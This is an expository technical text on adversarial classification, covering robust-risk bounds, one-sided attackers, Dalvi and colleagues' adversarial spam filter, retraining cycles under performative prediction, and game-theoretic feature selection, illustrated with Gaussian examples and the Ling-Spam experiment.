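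$$\min_f R_A(f) = \tfrac12\,(1-D_\epsilon),\qquad D_\epsilon=\min_{\text{matchings}} P\big(d(x_0,x_1)>2\epsilon\big).$$

This kind of problem is called optimal transport, which means matching one distribution with another at the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a pair is 1 if it is too far apart and 0 otherwise.

If two inputs from different classes are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, attackers can move both to the point halfway between them, so every classifier must get at least one wrong. The part of the result that is harder to prove is that the best classifier makes only the errors these pairs force. When $\epsilon=0$, $D_\epsilon$ becomes the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes risk.

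Bhagoji and colleagues had proved a version that covers nearly any specification of which inputs attackers can turn into which others, not just those based on distance. In this version, two inputs are close if attackers can turn both into the same input.

Researchers can compute the matching for real samples to find how much of the gap is unavoidable on them. Pydi and Jog computed it for two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The lowest possible risk was still zero when attackers could change every pixel by up to 40/255 of its range, so on those samples the whole gap is avoidable in principle. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with the best trained defences of the time and found that the defences' risk exceeded it by more as attackers were allowed larger changes.

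But a lowest risk of zero on a sample is little evidence of the lowest risk on new images. A few thousand photographs lie far apart, and a classifier can exploit the empty space between them. When Pydi and Jog spread each photograph into a cloud of similar ones, the lowest risk under a different attack rose from 0 to at least 0.25. The split on real data therefore depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about inputs outside the sample.

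### What changes when only one class can move

In most of this theory, attackers can perturb both classes, whereas spammers and fraudsters change only the malicious one. If the attacker's budget is a distance and inputs can vary continuously, the lowest risk when only the malicious class can move, with a budget of $2\epsilon$, equals the lowest risk when both classes can move, with a budget of $\epsilon$.

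To see why, start with a classifier for the two-sided problem and expand its flagged region by $\epsilon$ in every direction.

- A benign input causes a false positive in the two-sided problem if attackers can push it into the flagged region, which means it is within $\epsilon$ of that region. Those are exactly the inputs that the expanded region contains.
- A malicious input is safely caught in the two-sided problem if everything within $\epsilon$ of it is flagged. Everything within $2\epsilon$ of it then lies in the expanded region, so a one-sided attacker can't free it either.

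The expanded classifier therefore does at least as well in the one-sided problem. Shrinking the flagged region by $\epsilon$ converts classifiers in the other direction.

In the Gaussian example, a two-sided budget of 1 and a one-sided budget of 2 give the same lowest risk, 0.1587, but different best thresholds. In the two-sided model, the best threshold stays at 2, so changing it can't reduce the risk under attack, and protection adds no risk when there is no attack. In the one-sided model, the best threshold is 1. Moving the threshold there reduces the risk under attack by 0.1027 but adds 0.0573 when there is no attack. A defender who used the two-sided model against a one-sided attacker would calculate the lowest risk correctly but keep the wrong threshold.

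The attack-optimal detector can be more lenient than the best detector without an attack. Suppose both classes have a mean score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for benign scores and 2 for malicious ones, so unusually high and unusually low scores are both suspicious. Without an attack, the best detector flags scores more than 1.36 from zero. For a two-sided budget of 0.5, Pydi and Jog's formula moves the boundary out to 2.35. Expanding the flagged region by 0.5 then gives the boundary for a one-sided budget of 1, which is 1.85. The attack-optimal detector stops flagging scores between 1.36 and 1.85 from zero because, under attack, flagging them would catch too few attackers to justify the false positives.

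Some work treats the one-sided problem directly. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019), the attacker picks a distribution from a given set, while everyone else's data follow a fixed distribution. Farokhi (2019) applies a one-sided model to the health records of 70,000 people in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*. In his scenario, applicants with heart disease forge their records to pass a life-insurance check, and the classifier has to clear about 90% of healthy people.

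The original classifier missed 20% of people with heart disease when there was no forgery and 97.6% when there was. Under forgery, a classifier that Farokhi optimised against the forgers missed 63.0%, so a little under half of the rise was avoidable. That share is approximate, because Farokhi allowed only linear classifiers and linear forgeries and fitted Gaussian distributions to data that aren't quite Gaussian.

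### How far the boundary moves

If the attack-optimal classifier is always close to the clean-optimal one, a defender can search for it nearby. Pydi and Jog prove a bound of this kind for classifiers that minimise a smooth training loss instead of counting errors. Let $w_0$ and $w_A$ be the clean-optimal and attack-optimal parameters. Suppose that at $w_0$ the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input. Suppose also that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, so that moving a distance $s$ from $w_0$ adds at least $\lambda s^2/2$ to the clean risk. Then

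$$\lVert w_A-w_0\rVert \le \sqrt{2\epsilon L/\lambda}.$$

The proof starts with a defender who keeps $w_0$. The attack raises this defender's risk by at most $\epsilon L$, so the lowest risk under attack is at most $R(w_0)+\epsilon L$. The clean risk of $w_A$ can't exceed its risk under attack, so it is at most $\epsilon L$ higher than the clean risk of $w_0$. Strong convexity then limits the distance between $w_A$ and $w_0$. The bound also holds for one-sided attackers with the same budget, since they can do no more harm than two-sided ones.

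No such bound holds for error counts in general. In the Gaussian example, the best rule jumps from a threshold near 0 to either passing everything or flagging everything once the budget exceeds 4.

For small budgets, though, the shape of the clean-optimal boundary limits how far the attack-optimal boundary can move from it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider a defender who can use any classifier and attackers who can move points in both classes by up to $\epsilon$. They assume that the two class densities cross cleanly at the clean-optimal boundary. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is then at most of order $\epsilon$ if the clean-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ if it has corners.

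An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ features. With ten features, making the attacker 1,000 times weaker shrinks that bound by a factor of less than 2, while the new bounds shrink by factors of 1,000 and about 32. For one-sided attacks, the conversion adds a shift of half the budget, which doesn't change the order of either new bound.

The two boundaries can have different shapes even when the distance between them is bounded. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on nonparametric classification, show that attacks can make fine detail in the boundary not worth keeping. Suppose the more common class inside a narrow pocket of width $h$ differs from the one around it. A classifier can follow the pocket, but attackers can then exploit every input within the attack radius $r$ of its edges, which adds risk proportional to $r$. Or it can ignore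 the pocket and misclassify what is inside, which adds risk proportional to $h^2$ if the chance that an input is malicious changes at a steady rate across the pocket.

Ignoring the pocket therefore gives lower risk under attack when $h$ is below roughly $\sqrt r$. With an attack radius of 0.01, this means ignoring pockets up to about 0.1 wide, ten times the radius. One-sided attackers create the same choice, because they can move into a benign pocket or out of a malicious one.

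### Learning the attack-optimal classifier from data

So far we have assumed that the defender knows the distributions. A defender who has only a sample faces a further conflict, because the amount of smoothing that is best for clean data can be too little under attack. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a learned classifier's risk exceeds the lowest clean risk. They prove that, for a range of attack radii, no learning method can reduce this excess at the best possible rate both with and without an attack.

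In one of their cases, with a single feature and an attack radius of $n^{-1/2}$, the best method's excess risk under attack falls as $n^{-3/8}$. If the method must also achieve the best rate on clean data, its excess risk under attack falls only as $n^{-1/3}$. The ratio between the two risks grows slowly with $n$. Ignoring constants, it is about 1.8 with a million examples.

The conflict may be mild in practice. In a simulation with 400 examples, Zhang and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing either by ordinary validation or by validation under attack. Compared with ordinary validation, validation under attack lowered the risk under attack, especially at larger attack radii, and raised the clean risk only modestly.

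Finding the attack-optimal boundary everywhere takes far more data than achieving a low average risk. Morris and colleagues prove a guarantee for samples that requires roughly $\epsilon^{-2d}$ examples when the boundary is smooth. With five features ($d = 5$) and a radius of $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about ten billion examples, ignoring constants. They expect a better proof could reduce this to about $\epsilon^{-d}$, which would still be 100,000 examples.

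Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, show that if each class has a density and its inputs form one connected region, then outside a degenerate case the classifier with the lowest risk under attack is unique, and classifiers fitted to larger and larger samples converge to it. They also prove that the lowest risk under attack on a sample is approximately normally distributed around its own average, with a spread of order $1/\sqrt n$. That average may differ from the true lowest risk, so a narrow spread across samples doesn't by itself show that an estimate of the unavoidable part of the risk is accurate. To centre the normal approximation on a population value, Kim and Kwon have to use a smoothed version of the risk.

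## Refitting the classifier to a known attack

To find the attack-optimal classifier, a defender has to predict how attackers would respond to every candidate classifier. A simpler plan is to wait for an attack on the current filter, work out how it changes malicious inputs, and fit a new filter to the changed inputs. In game theory, this is called a best response, a player's best choice when the other player's choice is fixed and known. Dalvi and colleagues developed this method in detail for spam filters. It worked extremely well against the attack it was fitted to, but the next attack can defeat it.

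### Two players with costs

The method starts from a game between a defender with classifier $C$ and an attacker with transformation $A$. The defender gets utility $u_C(\hat y, y)$ for assigning label $\hat y$ to an input of true class $y$, and pays $V_i$ to measure feature $i$. The attacker gets $u_A(\hat y, y)$ and pays $W(x,x')$ to turn $x$ into $x'$. Their expected utilities are

$$U_C = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_C\big(C(A(x)),y\big) - \sum_{i\ \text{measured}} V_i\Big],$$

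$$U_A = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)),y\big) - W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big].$$

Measurement costs matter in fields such as counter-terrorism, where collecting a fact about someone takes staff and intrudes on privacy. These costs are negligible for email, so the spam experiments don't test that part of the model.

A Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, would be the ideal solution. Finding one is impractical because even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ possible classifiers. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi note in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that the game allows each player only one move to keep it tractable. The defender trains an ordinary filter on clean data, the attacker changes the malicious data to evade it, and the defender refits the filter to the changed data.

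The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. The log of the odds that a message is spam is then a constant plus one contribution from each feature:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{malicious})}{P(x_i\mid\text{benign})}.$$

In the experiments, the defender scores 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a missed spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for a false positive. When a false positive scores −10, flagging a message instead of passing it gains 2 points if the message is spam and loses 11 if it is legitimate. The filter should therefore flag a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 11/2, or 5.5.

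### The cheapest disguise

A spammer whose message gets flagged has to reduce its log odds to the threshold. Call the required reduction the message's gap, $g(x)$. Changing feature $i$ to the value $v$ reduces the log odds by $\Delta_{i,v}$ and costs $W_{i,v}$. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise solves an integer program:

$$\min \sum_{i,v} W_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,v}\Delta_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge g(x), \qquad \sum_v \delta_{i,v}\le 1 \ \text{for each } i.$$

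The last condition gives each feature at most one new value. The spammer uses the disguise if it costs less than the gain from getting through, and otherwise sends the original.

Starting with the changes that reduce the log odds most per unit of cost doesn't always give the lowest total cost. Suppose the log odds must fall by 6. One change reduces them by 5 at a cost of 4, and two others each reduce them by 3 at a cost of 3. The first change has the best ratio but isn't enough by itself, and adding either of the others brings the total cost to 7. The two smaller changes are enough together, at a total cost of 6.

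This is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues round the log odds to whole numbers and use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller problems. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by $w$ using only the first $i$ features. Then

$$F(i,w) = \min_v\big[\,F(i-1,\;w-\Delta_{i,v}) + W_{i,v}\,\big],$$

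where leaving a feature alone is one of the options, with no cost and no reduction. The starting values are $F(i,w)=0$ when $w\le 0$, since nothing remains to be done, and $F(0,w)=\infty$ when $w>0$. The running time grows with the gap times the total number of feature values, and finer rounding brings the answer as close to the optimum as desired.

### Correcting the malicious distribution

The defender can now predict what each spam message will turn into and correct the malicious distribution accordingly. Dalvi and colleagues split the sum over originals that end up as $x'$ into disguised and undisguised messages:

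$$p_A(x'\mid\text{malicious}) = \sum_{x\ne x',\;A(x)=x'} p(x\mid\text{malicious}) \;+\; I(x')\,p(x'\mid\text{malicious}).$$

Here $I(x')$ is 1 if a spammer would send $x'$ unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because every disguise costs too much. Otherwise $I(x')$ is 0. The refitted filter uses the corrected probability in the usual Bayes rule.

The first term makes the filter more likely to flag messages that would serve as good disguises, and the second makes it less likely to flag some messages that look like obvious spam. Suppose naive Bayes would flag a message that a spammer could easily disguise. Under the model, no spammer will send that message undisguised, or use it as a disguise, because it would be flagged. Both terms are then zero, so the refitted filter lets the message through.

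The first sum can run over exponentially many originals. To shorten the search, Dalvi and colleagues prove that if $x'$ is the lowest-cost disguise of $x$, it is also the lowest-cost disguise of any message made by applying only some of the same changes to $x$. The proof assumes that changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly. The defender can therefore start with originals that differ from $x'$ in a single feature. Summing over only those gives a lower bound on the first term, and this bound worked well in the experiments.

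When computing the utility of flagging a message, the printed algorithm mistakenly uses the penalty for missing a spam message instead of the penalty for a false positive. If the false-positive penalty is 10, a filter implemented as printed would flag messages when the odds of spam exceed 1, rather than 5.5.

### The Ling-Spam experiment

Ling-Spam is a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. Dalvi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and simulated three kinds of attack. The spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through. In the first attack, the spammer lost 1 point for each added word, so could add up to 20 words. In the second, the loss depended on the length of the added text, which allowed up to 200 added characters. In the third, the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from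 WordNet, a lexical database.

The table gives the results at a false-positive penalty of 10. The last column follows from the error counts and utilities, and a perfect filter would score 1.

| Attack | Filter | Missed spam | False positives | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | naive Bayes | 94 | 2 | 0.93 |
| added words | naive Bayes | 481 | 2 | 0.66 |
| added words | refitted | 93 | 0 | 0.94 |
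| added characters | naive Bayes | 477 | 2 | 0.66 |
| added characters | refitted | 94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| synonyms | naive Bayes | 408 | 2 | 0.71 |
| synonyms | refitted | 164 | 1 | 0.88 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The refitted filter missed 93, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed with no attack. It also missed one fewer at penalties of 100 (123 against 124) and 1,000 (164 against 165). This is probably because the spammer had no need to alter the messages that already passed, so the refitted filter caught the altered messages and kept missing the others. Synonym swaps were harder to detect, presumably because a message with a few words swapped looks more like ordinary mail than one padded with the twenty most innocent words available.

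The refitted filter also produced fewer false positives. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers are unlikely to send spam unaltered, so the filter can pass legitimate messages that look like unaltered spam. This works only while spammers keep altering their spam.

### What the experiment assumes

The method relies on five assumptions. Both players know all of each other's costs and utilities, and the attacker knows the naive Bayes model. The attacker believes the defender will keep using that model. The defender believes the attacker will use the lowest-cost disguise. The original training data is clean. The costs satisfy the two-step condition above.

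The second assumption matters most. The attacker in the experiment disguises spam to get past naive Bayes, and the refitted filter then classifies those same messages. The 93 misses therefore show how the new filter performs against an attack designed for the old one. Measuring the new filter's own risk under attack would require the attacker to disguise the spam again, this time to get past the new filter.

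Some of the other assumptions are easier to relax. To imitate ordinary drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a second collection of 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. Both did only marginally worse than when trained on the second collection. This suggests that they can handle changes in topic and vocabulary, but the experiment didn't include an attacker who reacts to the refit.

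### Why refitting looks so good

In the Gaussian example, the original detector flags every score above 2, and attackers can lower a malicious score by up to 2. If they make the smallest change that evades detection, they lower scores between 2 and 4 to exactly 2 and leave the rest unchanged.

The malicious class now has a pile at exactly 2, containing 47.7% of its inputs. Between 2 and 4 it is empty. A defender who refits without restrictions will flag the pile, pass everything in the empty stretch, and flag scores above 4. Benign scores have a continuous distribution, so almost none are exactly 2, and only 0.003% are above 4. The refitted rule still misses the 2.28% of malicious inputs that started below 2. Its risk on this data is

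$$\tfrac12(0.00003)+\tfrac12(0.0228) = 0.0114.$$

That is half the lowest clean risk, 0.0228. The attack has helped the defender by moving nearly half of the malicious inputs out of the range where they overlapped with benign inputs and onto one recognisable point.

The advantage disappears when attackers adapt to the new rule. Malicious inputs that started between 2 and 4 now pass unchanged, and those between 4 and 6 need only drop to 4. Every malicious input that started at 6 or below, 97.7% of the class, therefore gets through. The risk rises to about 0.489, nearly double the original detector's risk under attack of 0.261.

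A real detector would flag a narrow band instead of a single point, but attackers could avoid the band just as easily. The empty stretch is the more serious weakness, because the refitted rule passes inputs there that any sensible detector would have caught.

The defender gets better training data from a crude attack. If attackers lower every malicious score by 2, the refitted rule is the attack-optimal threshold of 1. Its risk on that data is 0.1587, far higher than 0.0114, but attackers who adapt to the new rule can't raise it further. So the defender can't choose between two refitted rules by comparing their risks on the attacks they were fitted to.

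### Repeating the cycle

Suppose the defender refits after every attack, always using only the latest data, and attackers always answer with the smallest change that works. The rules then go as follows:

| Refits so far | Scores the rule flags | Risk on the data used to fit it | Risk after attackers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 2 | 0.0228 | 0.2614 |
| 1 | exactly 2; above 4 | 0.0114 | 0.4886 |
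| 2 | 2 to 4; above 6 | 0.0227 | 0.5113 |
| 3 | exactly 2; 4 to 6; above 8 | 0.0114 | 0.5000 |
| 4 | 2 to 4; 6 to 8; above 10 | 0.0227 | 0.5114 |

The rule alternates between flagging and passing the range from 2 to 4. When it flags the range, attackers leave, so the refitted rule passes it and they return. The defender measures a risk of about 0.01 or 0.02 after each refit, but the risk rises to about 0.5 after each attack.

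Dalvi and colleagues found a similar alternation when they played repeated rounds of their game on Ling-Spam, with the attacker adding words. In each round, the attacker fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and attacked that model. The defender's average utility kept switching between two values.

Suppose the filter associates the word "syntax" with legitimate mail. Spammers add it to their messages, and the next filter learns that it is common in spam. Spammers then drop the word, so it rarely appears in the next round of spam, and the filter trained on that round associates it with legitimate mail again. Spammers then go back to using it.

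Even in this repeated game, Dalvi and colleagues tested each refitted filter on an attack that came before it. The refitted filters beat plain naive Bayes in every round. This shows that refitting after an attack helps against that attack, but not how the filters would do if the attacker then responded to them.

Restricting the defender to a single threshold would rule out the strange patterns in the table, but it wouldn't end the cycle. Suppose scores come in steps of 0.1. Starting from 2, each refit lowers the threshold by one step to catch the pile, and attackers move the pile one step further down. After about ten rounds, the threshold has passed the attack-optimal value without staying there and is close to 1. Catching the pile again would add too many false positives, so the next refit leaves it uncaught and raises the threshold to about 3, where the remaining malicious scores begin.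 Attackers then stop disguising items that score between 2 and 3, and the following refit returns the threshold to 2.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves a related result for people who change their features so that a threshold rule accepts them. If everyone makes the smallest change that gets them accepted, some thresholds stay the same after retraining. But if even a tiny random share of people never change their features, no such threshold exists, and retraining alternates between two values. The theorem doesn't directly cover one-sided attacks, but the mechanism is similar, with benign inputs in place of the people who never change.

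Real data don't always show a pile at the cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who knew an app's exact decision rule still responded erratically. But scores on New York school exams bunched just above the pass marks until reforms stopped teachers from adjusting grades. A malware author who can repeatedly scan trial versions has knowledge and control more like the teachers', so a pile is more plausible in that case. Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that with enough noise in the responses, at least locally stable thresholds exist again, meaning that small adjustments don't improve them.

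### When retraining settles down

Dalvi and colleagues left open the question of when the repeated game converges. *Performative Prediction*, which treats the data distribution as a function $D(\theta)$ of the deployed model's parameters, gives a partial answer. Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on example $z$. The performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

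When the response is an attack and the loss is the cost of errors, this is the risk under attack, and the model that minimises it is the attack-optimal classifier. Retraining does something else. It holds the latest distribution fixed and finds the best model for it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if $G(\theta)=\theta$, so that retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The paper proves that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

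- **Limited response.** Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $sd$. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smooth loss.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in either the example or the parameters.
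- **Strongly convex loss.** The loss curves upward in the parameters at a rate of at least $\gamma$ everywhere.

Retraining converges if $\rho = s\beta/\gamma$ is below 1. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differs by at most $sd$, so the gradients of their retraining objectives differ by at most $\beta s d$. Because the objectives have curvature of at least $\gamma$, their minima are at most $\beta s d/\gamma = \rho d$ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\rho$. Cutting that distance a thousandfold takes at most 10 rounds when $\rho=0.5$, and at most 66 when $\rho=0.9$.

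If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared error. The true value is 1 if the prediction is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Performative risk is lowest at a prediction of 1/2, which retraining never reaches.

In the Gaussian example with a single threshold, the attackers' response is limited. Near a threshold of 2, a small change in the threshold moves the malicious scores by only about 1.3 times as much on average. Refitting may still not converge, because the loss is a count of errors, which is neither smooth nor convex. It is more likely to converge if the defender trains with a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss with a penalty on large parameters.

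The authors simulated this with credit records for 18,357 people, using such a loss. Applicants could change three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines, and shifted them in proportion to the model's weights. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants' response was weak and oscillated when it was strong. Only the weakest response satisfied the theorem's condition, so the condition appears to be stricter than necessary. But applicants who would repay shifted as well as those who would default, and they all shifted smoothly whether or not it changed the bank's decision, whereas an evading attacker stops as soon as the input passes.

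### A stable model need not be a good one

Even when retraining converges, it may not reach the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the data that it produces, but a different model might produce data that is easier to classify. Stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, while the model with the lowest performative risk corresponds to the leader's choice in a Stackelberg game, where one player commits first and the other responds.

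*Performative Prediction* proves that a defender who retrains until the model stops changing ends up near the optimal model if the loss depends only weakly on the data. If a unit change in an example changes the loss by at most $L_z$, the two models are at most $2L_z s/\gamma$ apart. This bound is also small when attackers respond weakly (small $s$) or the loss is strongly curved (large $\gamma$).

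But the bound can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, even when the conditions for convergence hold. Take the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2-\theta z$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and suppose deploying $\theta$ moves $z$ to $0.8\theta$. The best model for a given $z$ is $\theta=z$, so each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8 and the sequence converges to 0. The performative risk is $\tfrac12\theta^2-0.8\theta^2=-0.3\theta^2$, which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. The bound allows a distance of 1.6 between the stable model and a model with the lowest performative risk. The actual distance is 1, half the width of the range.

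We have no reason to expect a spam filter's loss to look like this one, but the example shows that a filter can stop changing under retraining and still do poorly against adaptive attackers.

### Beyond the original conditions

When $\rho$ is 1 or more and simple retraining fails, a better algorithm is unlikely, in general, to find a stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that responds linearly. A defender can always reduce $\rho$ by penalising large parameters more heavily, which raises $\gamma$, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that doing so may remove the equilibria that mattered.

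The oscillations above depend on the defender retraining only on the latest attack. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds, and that it can converge faster than any guarantee possible for ordinary retraining.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the restrictions on how the data responds. The defender retrains on the whole history and then picks at random among all the models deployed so far. For strongly convex losses, this mixture becomes stable over the rounds, meaning no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, retraining on the whole history brings the predictions close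 to the optimum of 1/2.

For general convex losses, gradient descent gives the same kind of guarantee, but reaching an error of 0.001 can take on the order of a million deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers reduce this to roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments for $d$ parameters and error $\varepsilon$. With ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also show that when $\rho\le 1$, the defender can average the parameters of the models in their mixture to get a single stable model.

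These results still require a convex loss, and a neural network's loss usually isn't convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes some progress towards covering neural networks by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. A stable mixture also doesn't necessarily have low risk under attack. The guarantee compares it with other models on data that attackers aimed at the mixture, but attackers would have responded differently to those other models.

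### Attackers who foresee the refit

All these models of retraining assume, as Dalvi and colleagues do, that attackers respond to the current model without considering the next one. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that this is reasonable only if the defender updates slowly. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by evading it as it stands. But if it retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, they should choose the messages that will get past the retrained filter most often.

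Foresight can help the defender as well as the attacker. Zrnic and colleagues study a linear regression model in which people all shift their features by the same amount, up to some limit, to raise their predicted scores. A larger shift makes the retrained model rely less on those features, so people who foresee retraining may hold back. When the true weights have length 1 and the limit is 2, they shift by only 1. Their average gain is then 0.5 and the decision-maker's excess loss is 0.25, whereas both would be 0.4 if the decision-maker committed first to the best fixed model. Zrnic and colleagues also study a logistic regression model where only one class can shift its features, which is closer to spam filtering. They prove that neither side does worse there when people foresee retraining than when the decision-maker commits first.

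The restraint depends on treating the attackers as one player. A single spammer among thousands barely affects the next refit, so a spammer who held back would lose clicks today, mostly for the benefit of competitors.

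## Which features stay useful after attackers adapt

A refitted classifier can use only the features that the detector measures. If attackers can easily make those features look benign, the two classes will overlap in the data used for each refit. A defender who picks features for their accuracy on past data may pick the ones that are easiest for attackers to change. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, instead propose predicting the disguise that attackers will settle on, refitting the classifier to it, and judging the features by the errors that remain.

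### A game in which attackers expect the refit

In this two-move game, attackers first choose one transformation $T$ for the whole malicious class. The defender then observes the transformed data and refits, using the rule $h_T$ with the lowest expected loss on that data. The attackers anticipate this refit and choose the transformation that will benefit them most after it, whereas the attackers in Dalvi and colleagues' model tried to get past the filter already in place.

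Disguising an attack makes it less valuable to the attacker. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of malware that sends spam from hijacked computers and a detector that flags any computer sending too many emails. The attacker can evade the detector by sending fewer emails, but earns almost nothing from a computer that sends very little spam. The defender can't keep lowering the limit, because the detector would start to flag ordinary users.

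Let $g(T,x)$ be the profit from a transformed malicious input $x$ that gets through. The attackers' expected profit per malicious input is

$$W(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T(\cdot\mid\text{malicious})}\Big[g(T,x)\,\mathbf 1\{h_T(x)=\text{pass}\}\Big],$$

and they choose the transformation $T^e$ that maximises it. The equilibrium error is the share of all inputs, malicious and benign, that $h_{T^e}$ gets wrong. It is the error left after both sides have adapted.

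Attackers in this game want profit, and the defender's losses are only a side effect. They may use a much weaker disguise than the one that would hurt the defender most, so the equilibrium error can be much lower than the worst-case error.

### How expensive a disguise has to be

In the first experiment, the detector measures one feature. Benign values follow $N(5, 0.64)$ and make up 65% of inputs, while malicious values follow $N(1, 0.36)$. Attackers multiply every malicious value by a number $T$. Each undetected input earns them 1, minus a penalty $a$ for each unit its value has changed, with a minimum of zero.

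Before any attack, the best classifier has an error of 0.0022 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If attackers can change the feature without penalty, their best choice is to multiply it by about 4. The malicious values then average 4, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and spread across the whole benign range. The refitted classifier treats values between about 3.5 and 6.7 as benign. It misses 45% of malicious inputs and flags 4.6% of benign ones, so the error rises to about 0.19.

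Modest penalties hardly reduce the equilibrium error. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 0.2 and weighted a false positive 1, 2 or 10 times as heavily as a miss. The equilibrium error stayed between roughly 0.17 and 0.23 throughout, at least 40 times the initial error. It began to fall sharply only at higher penalties, and came close to its initial level at about 0.7.

The running Gaussian example shows where such a threshold comes from. Benign scores follow $N(0,1)$, malicious scores follow $N(4,1)$, and attackers lower every malicious score by $s$. The refitted threshold lies halfway between the two means, so the miss rate is $\Phi(-(4-s)/2)$ and the attackers' profit is

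$$W(s) = (1-as)\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{4-s}{2}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best $s$ for each penalty. In the table, we assume that the classifier misses half of the malicious inputs at $s=4$, where the classes coincide.

| Penalty per unit | Reduction attackers choose | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or less | 4 | 0.5000 |
| 0.21 | 3 | 0.3085 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.1587 |
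| 0.49 | 1 | 0.0668 |
| 1.19 or more | 0 | 0.0228 |

A penalty of 0.15 takes away 60% of the profit from each undetected input but doesn't help the defender, because a complete disguise is still the attackers' best option. Doubling the penalty to 0.30 cuts the error by two thirds. Above 1.19, attackers don't alter their inputs, so raising the penalty further has no effect.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues measure a detector's success by the defender's own error or expected loss rather than by how little attackers disguise their inputs. They do so because, when false positives are heavily penalized, the refitted classifier lets through more legitimate and malicious inputs, and attackers can earn good profits with little effort.

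### When the best classifier passes everything

Many spam features are binary, such as whether a message comes from a blacklisted address. In the next experiment, 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail have the feature, and 80% of all mail is spam. Attackers remove the feature from each spam message that has it with probability $T$. Let $r$ be the loss from a false positive when a miss has a loss of 1. The refitted filter then flags messages with the feature if

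$$0.8\times0.8\,(1-T) > r\times0.2\times0.1,$$

and messages without it if

$$0.8\,(0.2+0.8T) > r\times0.2\times0.9.$$

For $r=3$, the first condition holds when $T<29/32$ and the second when $T>19/32$. Between those values the filter flags all mail. No spam would get through, so spammers stop at $T=19/32$. At that point the filter still passes messages without the feature, which now include 67.5% of the spam. The expected loss per message is 0.60, up from 0.22 before the attack. Blocking all mail would also have a loss of 0.60, so the filter would switch to it if $T$ rose any further.

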